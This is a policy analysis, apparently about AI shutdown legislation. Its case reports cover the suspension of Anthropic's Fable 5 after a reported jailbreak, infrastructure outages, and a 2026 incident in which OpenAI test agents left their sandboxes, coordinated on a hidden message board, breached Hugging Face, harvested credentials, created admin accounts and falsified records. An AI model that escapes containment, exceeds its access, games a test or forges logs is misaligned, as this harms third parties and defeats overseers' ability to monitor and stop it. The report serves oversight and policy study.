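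Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, makes the opposite prediction in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. He compares the bill to the brakes on a car, and expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to sell into higher-stakes markets and "win customers their competitors can't". This is plausible where the developer controls the shutdown, since a hospital would probably rather buy an agent that its supplier can stop. But the hospital's worry is that a foreign government could stop an agent that is working well, and better shutdown controls don't help with that if someone else can use them.

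A stronger reply for Lieu is that the risk exists even without his bill. The Commerce Department has already cut off foreign users through an export law not designed for the purpose. Lieu says he wants the government to have a "clear authority and process". Foreign customers might prefer a published procedure with defined incidents, notice and appeals to an improvised one.

However, H.R. 9917 would add to the government's powers without replacing any. The Commerce Department could still use export controls, which the bill's notice and appeal rules would not cover. The bill's definitions are also so broad that the procedure gives a foreign customer little idea of when a stop might come. Congress could offer more reassurance by limiting how long an order lasts without renewal and by letting foreign operators of essential services request an exemption or a delay. Some allies might still want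 a model they can run on their own soil, because Washington could withdraw an exemption.

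## Case reports: shutdowns and outages that reached too far

Anthropic's suspension of two of its models in June 2026 is the clearest known case of a deliberate AI shutdown that went further than the government order behind it. But the models had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on them. The best evidence of what happens to hospitals, airlines and banks when their computers stop without warning comes from accidental outages.

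### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that might help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work, under the Project Glasswing programme. The government worried that someone could get round Fable 5's safeguards and so obtain something like Mythos 5.

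On the Thursday evening, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that supplies much of its computing, told officials that its researchers had found such a bypass, or "jailbreak". Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day, mostly from unnamed people on both sides. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1pm, according to someone at Anthropic, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which the caller did not describe. The formal order arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10pm.

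Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter. Anthropic would need an "individually-validated license" to export either model from the United States or give a foreign national access to one anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers, and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which already handled the requests that Fable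 5's safeguards blocked.

Lutnick relied on two powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence if its product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a worldwide ban on those grounds, covering every foreign person, as unprecedented.

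It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software does not, and Congress was considering a bill to cover remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the law already did. The government's most likely answer is that a rival could extract the technology by training its own model on a very large number of Fable 5's replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the regulations don't treat giving someone in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

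Six days after the order, members of Congress questioned its legal basis in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Skipping them saved time, but it also meant that no formal step required anyone to ask the Energy Department whether a power company was using the models.

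### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side the next day. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" when Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. In his letter, Lutnick instead stressed the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

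Anthropic replied that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. On 12 June it said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could write it, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least powerful models.

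Anthropic had a strong interest in playing the danger down. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her. But Anthropic named the models it had tested, so Amazon or the government could have checked its claim. The administration does not appear to have published any technical evidence. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, and pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at the center tested the old safeguards and their replacements and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old ones made an emergency order necessary.

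The government's best argument is that the bypass was a warning. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On this view, the flaws that Amazon's researchers found were unimportant in themselves, but they showed that the safeguards could fail, and a better bypass might have released much more. This is a reasonable argument for raising p, the chance that the danger is real. It would also apply to every future model of that strength, since Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

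If Anthropic's tests were sound, the suspension was both too broad and too narrow. It cut off everyone's access to a general-purpose model, but the ability that had alarmed officials remained available from several other models, including some of Anthropic's.

### No narrower than the customer records

Anthropic said it cut everyone off because the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A typical online service knows a customer's email address, payment card and internet address. The internet address gives a rough location, which might have helped Anthropic block use outside the United States, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country. Even checking passports would not have settled every case, because by the Harvard Law Review essay's reading, lawful residents of the United States did not count as foreign nationals.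 On that reading, the order allowed a French engineer who had settled in Ohio to use Fable 5, but not her French colleague on a two-week visit.

Business accounts made the sorting even harder, because many people can use one company's account and software can send requests with no person present. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a firm might violate the rules if its foreign employees reached the model indirectly, through an internal tool or an agent that passed on their data. Anthropic would have needed to know who worked for each customer and what each of that customer's tools did.

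The same problem would arise with any order that singles out a type of user. An operator can target a cutoff only as precisely as it can reliably tell its users apart. If the order allows no exceptions, the operator has to cut off every distinguishable group that might contain even one person the order covers, however few people the government had in mind. Anthropic could not find any large group of Fable 5 users that was certain to contain no foreign nationals, so the order in effect covered everyone.

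A fairly good nationality check would not have helped much. Suppose that 100 million of Fable 5's users (an invented figure) were foreign nationals and that Anthropic's check caught 99% of them. A million people would still have had prohibited access, and Anthropic could have been prosecuted for it. As with the fines in H.R. 9917, the company risked punishment only for stopping too little. An order that required reasonable efforts, or gave the company a week to sort its customers, could have led to a much narrower shutdown.

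The government solved this two weeks later by listing approved organisations, so Anthropic could match its accounts against a list of names instead of working out anyone's nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's new letter of 26 June, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies.

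On the first evening, the government could have suspended Mythos 5 only for the organisations that worried officials, because few organisations had the model and Anthropic knew who they were. That would have let defenders keep a security tool. There was no comparable list of users for Fable 5, because anyone could sign up. The annex was also imprecise, since organisations outside the United States had to keep waiting whether or not anyone suspected them of anything.

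In 2023, OpenAI was able to obey a similar order much more precisely. Italy's data protection authority told it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there at the end of March and kept it running elsewhere, then restored it four weeks later after making changes. An internet service can estimate where its users are, but users can fake their location by sending traffic through another country, so the block was incomplete.

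Nationality was a poor indicator of danger. An intelligence service that wanted Fable 5 could pay an American to open an account, while nearly all the foreign nationals who lost access were ordinary customers. AI companies could make such orders easier to carry out by collecting proof of nationality from everyone in advance, but hundreds of millions of people would have to hand over identity documents to prepare for a rare emergency, and the stored documents would attract thieves. Checking only the organisations that run essential services would be far less of a burden, and would let an operator leave them connected during a wider stop.

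Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had no fixed date for its return. During the suspension Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, so the user still gets a reply, but a somewhat worse one.

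This stop was far narrower than the one it replaced, because it restricted one capability and left the rest of the model alone, but it took time to train. A cruder block on all requests to review or repair code might have been possible on the first evening, but by Sacks's account the officials had asked only for a repair or a withdrawal.

### What the suspension cost

Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, has given the most specific account of harm. It sued the government on 23 June, and The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its claim that the loss was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, who would have lost access even under a perfectly targeted order. Its American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from the users the order covered.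 Legion's claim is hard to accept in full, because it had used Fable 5 for three days at most and could go back to the models it had been using the week before.

The technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) thought that those three days had limited the immediate effect. The firms most at risk, as the National Law Review article notes, were those whose software automatically switches to the newest model, because they could have come to depend on Fable 5 without deciding to.

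The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because its users were trying to find security holes before attackers did. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to the Mythos line through Project Glasswing earlier that month. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), and some warned that the decision could weaken American defences. Their argument is plausible, since the order didn't take other tools away from attackers, but nobody seems to have shown that a particular flaw went unrepaired because of the order.

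The director of a European research group warned in CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* that the restriction could have far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks. No hospital, bank or power company appears to have reported losing a service in June, as one would expect when the model was three days old and the older ones kept working. The June case gives almost no guidance on what would happen if the same order covered every version of a model that had been in use for two years.

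### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes of error and days of repair

Outages can fill part of this gap. They differ from a deliberate AI shutdown because nobody chose what would fail or warned the people who relied on it, and most affected operating systems or cloud services rather than AI models. A shutdown with an hour's notice might do less damage than an outage of the same size. But officials may keep a shutdown in place for weeks, whereas engineers start repairing an outage as soon as they notice it.

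On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its protection software. The update supplied 21 inputs where the software expected 20. When the software tried to read the last one, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

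Withdrawing the update did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Many were stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting, so a technician had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file, often after finding a recovery key for its encrypted disk. CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get 99% of its Windows customers' machines back online. An AI company that withdraws a model should be able to restore it centrally, as Anthropic did, so the cost of repairing 8.5 million machines is a poor guide to the cost of a short AI shutdown. It may be a better guide to the cost of an emergency stop built into devices, if someone has to visit each device to restart it.

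The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4bn. Health care lost the most, at about $1.9bn, followed by banking at about $1.1bn. These modelled figures are far above the $200m assumed in the invented banking example for withdrawing an AI model, which suggests that D could be in the billions for a product used throughout the economy.

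Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later examined internet scans of about 2,200 American hospitals and found signs of disruption at 759 of them. About a fifth of the disrupted services dealt directly with patients, for example by giving staff access to health records. Of all the disrupted services, more than half were back within six hours, but about 8% took longer than two days. CrowdStrike rejected the study, partly because the researchers had not confirmed which hospitals used its software. The researchers also couldn't tell from the scans whether any patient was harmed.

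Macs and Linux machines did not crash, nor did Windows computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes, and the New York Stock Exchange opened as usual. The damage to air travel depended heavily on the airline. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $500m, while its main American rivals recovered much sooner. Delta's crew-assignment software could not catch up with the backlog, even after its computers had restarted. CrowdStrike and Delta have blamed each other for the slow recovery, but whoever is at fault, some customers will face disruption for much longer than a stop itself lasts.

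### Amazon's missing address

The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, on 20 October 2025 is closer to what would happen if a government closed a data-centre region. It began in northern Virginia, with a database service that many other AWS services use. Two automatic programs were updating the list of internet addresses that other computers used to find the database. One ran slowly and replaced a new list with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses, so other computers could not find the database even though it was still running.

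AWS engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the whole incident lasted about 15 hours. The system that starts new virtual servers had lost track of the physical machines beneath them, and it fell further behind when it tried to check all of them at once. AWS later said it had no established procedure for this. Its staff had to slow down incoming requests and selectively restart parts of the system. Officials who plan to shut down a region for two hours should allow for the possibility that recovery will take all day.

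The outage affected customers of Lloyds and Halifax in Britain, the website of the UK tax authority, payment apps such as Venmo, and the messaging service Signal. Parametrix estimated the direct losses of US companies at between $500m and $650m. CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, gave a very uncertain estimate of insured losses, between $38m and $581m.

Virtual servers already running in Virginia kept running, as did most services in Amazon's other regions. The estimates therefore understate the cost of powering off a region, which would stop those servers too. Some customers elsewhere still had trouble because a few of Amazon's worldwide functions, such as changes to access permissions, depended on Virginia, a dependency that a minister would not have seen on a map of data centres.

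Outages disrupted email, air travel and banking again in November 2026. They have now hit these industries often enough that anyone who orders a broad shutdown should assume airlines and banks will be among the first affected.

### When AI services fail

AI services have also had outages, most of them shorter. On 11 December 2024 OpenAI lost ChatGPT and the rest of its services for more than four hours. It had installed new monitoring software on all its large server clusters, and the software sent the clusters' control systems so many requests that they stopped responding. OpenAI's engineers soon knew the cause but could not remove the software, because they needed the overloaded control systems to do it. A shutdown command sent through those systems would have failed for the same reason, so an emergency stop needs a separate route.

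Two weeks later a data centre belonging to OpenAI's cloud provider lost power, and ChatGPT was down for several hours. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but someone at the provider had to switch to them by hand. A large AI service may be able to move out of a closed building but still need hours to do it. That delay counts in favour of closing buildings, at least against a system whose operators have not rehearsed the move, but honest customers would also lose service for longer.

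In June 2025 a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from its network. Errors continued for more than ten hours, and at the worst point about a third of ChatGPT requests failed. That November a fault at Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between many websites and their visitors, made both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach for about three hours, although the models themselves had not failed. A company with a second AI supplier as a fallback gains nothing in such a case if both suppliers use the same intermediary.

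Most public reports of these outages count complaints or failed requests and include little about how the failures affected people's work. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is more informative because researchers could compare people who lost access with people in neighbouring countries who kept it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. In their first analysis, output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that people made more use of tools to get round the block.

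The results changed in a later version of their study, which covered more than 36,000 programmers. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Whether losing the tool did harm, and how much, depended on who was using it and for what. The programmers could also go back to writing code by hand, which they had all been doing a few months earlier, so the study is a poor guide to how losing AI would affect people who have never worked without it.

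## Case reports: AI activity beyond the reach of a narrow stop

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent about two days inside the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had halted part of the same activity six days before the breach began, then let the tests resume. A week after Hugging Face locked the agents out, OpenAI discovered that they were its own. This is the best-documented case of an AI stop that was too narrow, although for much of July the bigger problem was that nobody at OpenAI knew there was any activity to stop.

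OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents wrote and planned. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company could redact their report, and their agreement with it excluded its safeguards and its response from the investigation. OpenAI is therefore the main source for the timing of its own alerts and stops, though much of what it admits is unflattering.

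### A stop that lasted two days

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But during training in May, agents had begun leaving each other notes on a shared internal service for installing software. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet use.

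On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The next day OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It also paused some evaluations while it made repairs. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

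OpenAI had repaired the service that the agents abused, then restarted the tests with agents inclined to abuse it again. The model behind most of the later activity had been trained while the first message board was running, and OpenAI found that its training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. A wider stop that kept this model switched off until somebody had worked out what the agents were doing would probably have prevented the breach. It would also have disrupted few people, because only a small number of OpenAI's researchers used the model.

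The people in charge didn't know enough to choose a longer pause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders of the July response didn't know that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant, even though other staff had seen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Under the expected-cost rule, the responders' estimate of p was too low. But a longer pause would have caused so little disruption that even a low p might have justified one.

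### From the breach to the last checkpoint

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat, and some came to believe that Hugging Face held clues about how the test was scored. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues attribute roughly 95% of the agents to the internal research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells.

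The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests. The damage was modest for such a deep intrusion, mainly because the agents wanted test answers and scoring details.

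Over the following weeks, a series of stops each left something running. One of them may have been an accident.

| Date | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 July | The shared service and a number of evaluations | The models, which returned to testing on 7 July |
| 12 July | Many of the agents, for unknown reasons | The other agents, still inside Hugging Face |
| 13 July | The agents' access to Hugging Face | Activity inside OpenAI's own network |
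| 19–20 July | All ExploitGym runs | Other work with the research model |
| 23–25 July | The research model, its close relatives and models derived from it | One little-used checkpoint |
| 29 July | That checkpoint | |

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the reviewers identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them, but don't know which. Activity on the message board fell sharply, but the remaining agents collected more credentials from Hugging Face's servers in four cloud regions and downloaded its source code early the next day. They could do this because the message board still held what the others had found. Stopping most of a group of agents may therefore prevent much less than most of the harm if the rest can continue the others' work.

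Hugging Face ended the breach on 13 July by locking the agents out and asking the cloud company Modal to remove them from a customer's rented environment that they had been using as a base. It did not know whose agents they were, and still did not know when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company could not say whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. Hugging Face could not have asked for the model to be shut down, because it did not know which developer to ask. OpenAI did not publicly name its own models until five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

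OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, more than eight days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's data. The alert was about an intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI connected these events to Hugging Face the next day.

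Finding every copy of the research model took longer still, even though the model had never left the company. A developer may keep many checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Staff had reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, and two days later OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint.

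None of these stops affected OpenAI's customers, because they applied only to the tests and the research model. An order to withdraw every model involved would have cut off everyone using GPT-5.6 Sol because of about 5% of the agents, which had been running without the commercial version's safeguards.

### Incidents that came to light months later

Other incidents in 2026 took longer to become known. In June, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but this came to light only in August. No shutdown power, however broad, would have helped during those weeks, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it. Earlier detection might have let someone withdraw the agent's access, one of the narrowest kinds of stop.

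Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest test was in April, more than three months before the public learned of it, although Anthropic may have known sooner. Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report, "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", adds that a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Stopping the model would not have removed the package from those systems. Google has also disclosed incidents during tests.

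In the Anthropic cases, stopping only the faulty tests would probably have been enough if someone had ordered it in time. The models were working inside tests that the company could end, and withdrawing the models from customers would not have helped the three organisations any further. Configuring the tests correctly would have been better than stopping them or withdrawing the models.

The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. We can infer little from the published cases about how often agents misbehave, since companies find only what they look for and disclose only part of what they find. The average delay between an incident and its discovery is also probably longer than these cases suggest, because incidents that nobody has noticed yet aren't counted.

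### Four ways to fall outside a stop

A narrow stop can be quick and correctly aimed and still miss part of the danger, often because related agents are working under other accounts. At OpenAI, the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent then assigned work to hundreds of others, so ending the first agent after that would have achieved very little.

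The agents were also using other people's accounts. On 10 July one of them found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users, which someone had left publicly exposed, and shared them on the message board. Suspending one account would have left the other 13 available, and suspending all 14, though more effective, would have locked out the real owners until they could get new credentials.

Access can also outlast the agent that obtained it. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. The two groups didn't have to be running at the same time. A stop that ends the agents but leaves their accounts open makes it easier for later agents to gain access. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 parts of the service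 that had carried messages, then began rebuilding the compromised systems from scratch.

**Automatic failover** is a different problem because it restarts work that someone meant to stop. Large online services run many copies of the same program. A load balancer, which shares out incoming requests, checks every few seconds whether each copy is answering and sends requests elsewhere if one isn't. Another program, the orchestrator, keeps a record of how many copies there should be. If there should be ten and only five are running, it starts five more, possibly in another region.

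This software responds to a government shutdown as it would to a power cut. If officials close a building that holds five of the ten copies, the orchestrator replaces them. To stop the service, the operator has to set the recorded number of copies to zero before anyone turns off the machines, and do the same in every region that keeps its own record. An order to the operator is therefore more likely to work than one to the building's owner.

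The operator also needs to control the orchestrator. By 19 July the agents had gained full administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters, which would have let them start and stop programs there. Failover played no reported part in the breach, but the agents spread their work over many short-lived environments and public services, and eSecurity Planet describes their command system as moving itself around. Taking down any one of those services would have hindered the agents at most slightly.

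**Copies that other companies hold** are outside the developer's direct control. In July, the agents' actions extended across several companies, but OpenAI could have stopped all of the agents by cutting off inference on its own servers. It could do this only because no other company hosted the models. When cloud companies also run a model, each has to receive the shutdown request, believe it and act on it. OpenAI needed more than a week to find the last checkpoint of a model that only its own staff used. This suggests that a developer with several outside hosts should keep a list of every copy rather than try to compile one during an emergency.

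Models derived from the dangerous one may share its faults. OpenAI stopped those too, although a model's descendants can be harder to identify than its copies. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the research model had influenced any commercial product indirectly, for example by producing training data for it. A developer that didn't keep records of such influence would have to choose between stopping too few of its models and stopping all of them.

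**Open-weight models** are the hardest limit on a stop, since no developer or host can withdraw them from everyone who has a copy. How much this matters depends on how far they trail the best closed models. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by about three months on average. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 in late September 2026. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's "Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family" (September 2026). A gap in points doesn't translate directly into months, and a model's general score may be a poor guide to its skill at hacking.

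OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. If OpenAI is right, withdrawing a closed model because of what it can do would only delay the danger. Shutting down a particular agent that runs on a closed model would still be just as useful, because that agent can do harm whether or not someone else could run a similar one on an open-weight model. Officials should therefore decide whether they are trying to end an attack or keep an ability from spreading, since a shutdown is much better suited to ending an attack.

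### Would the agents have resisted?

In artificial tests, some models have interfered with instructions to shut down. These tests can't show how often the same model would interfere when working for a hospital or a bank, with different instructions and other software checking its actions. They also don't show whether a model could defeat a shutdown method it can't access, such as an operator ending its process from a separate system.

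In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the breach, a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and controls that customers get. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and the experiments measured break-ins, not resistance to shutdown. They also can't show how a model would behave in a situation that nobody thought to test.

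The agents in July give little evidence either way, because nobody had told them to shut down. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of those still running assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and one told the others that its credential had stopped working. The agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries. The reviewers found only small trials, aimed at fooling the test's automatic scorer. Such records could still mislead responders who depend on them to decide what to stop.

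### Prevention or shutdown

Many security specialists would say that shutdown powers are irrelevant to all of these cases. The tests had weak isolation or the wrong settings, and nobody was watching closely enough. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that AI involvement "doesn't change the fix", which is to isolate whatever runs code, give each account as little access as possible and monitor the accounts that machines use. OpenAI could already stop its agents at any time. A law giving a minister the same power would not have helped on 11 July, because neither OpenAI nor the government knew about the attack. It is also doubtful that the AI Kill Switch Act would have covered the attack.

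The details of the breach support this objection. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing the impossible tasks might have removed most of the motive for the breach. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers, but they attacked another company because they believed that a scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Designing the test better would have cost far less than any shutdown system.

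OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the message board was busy by 9 July, but the company improved its monitoring after learning exactly what the agents had done, and the next incident may look different. Staff also have to act on an alert. On 27 June they received one, correctly traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue.

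People who want a reliable means of shutdown can accept nearly all of this, but they reply that prevention sometimes fails and a stop then limits the harm. Their best evidence is the events of 19 July, when agents read the 956 secrets two hours and forty minutes after the alert. If OpenAI had paused the tests within half an hour, the agents would probably not have read them. Its revised procedure for severe alerts would now require that pause unless staff could rule out a real problem. The responders didn't yet know which test was responsible, so they would have had to pause every test that could reach the affected service. A wide stop was the safer choice because no customers depended on those tests.

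A wider and longer stop on 5 July would probably have prevented the breach at Hugging Face. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI could have ended the attack by stopping ExploitGym alone, but it needed to detect the attack first. By 19 July, no stop could have helped Hugging Face, because its staff had locked the agents out six days earlier.

A much wider stop might have made things worse for the victim. Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. If a government had shut down AI services generally in response to an attack by an unknown agent, Hugging Face could have lost the tools it was using to find the intruder, while the agents' owner still did not know that it had anything to turn off.

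## Surveys and official guidance: how far infrastructure depends on AI

The damage from a broad AI shutdown would depend on what organisations use AI for and how well they could manage without it. Most official surveys ask the easier question of whether an organisation uses AI at all. A few also ask about its use in important functions or in live control, where software acts without waiting for a person.

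### Who uses AI, and for what

The share of US businesses that told the Census Bureau they use AI in any of their functions rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). In Britain, a government survey in early 2025 found that 16% of businesses used AI, according to the UK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. These figures are of little use for predicting the effects of a shutdown, because they count a florist who writes advertisements with a chatbot the same as a regional electricity company.

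The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. The British government's survey found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate used AI. A few months earlier, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, had found that 75% of the firms they surveyed did. Both figures can be right because the surveys covered different groups of firms. The government's category includes estate agents, and its survey found that large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI. The regulators heard from 118 financial firms, 50 of them UK banks.

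Finance has the most detailed figures on important functions. The two regulators ran their fourth survey in July 2026 and published the results in October as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Participation was voluntary (Whittaker, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), so firms with an interest in AI may have been more likely to reply. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), most of the detailed results rest on 105 full responses, and comparisons with 2024 need care because the respondents and questions changed.

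| Survey | Respondents | Main results | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, 2026 | US businesses | 22% use AI | Any use |
| UK government, early 2025 | UK businesses | 16% use AI | Any use |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | 118 financial firms | 75% use AI; 16% of uses are highly important; 2% of uses are fully autonomous | Any use, important functions and autonomy |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | 196 financial firms, 105 in full | 86% use AI; 2% have agents with broad autonomy | Any use, important functions and autonomy |
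| US health department, 2024 | Non-federal acute care hospitals | 71% use predictive AI in their records software | Use in care and administration |

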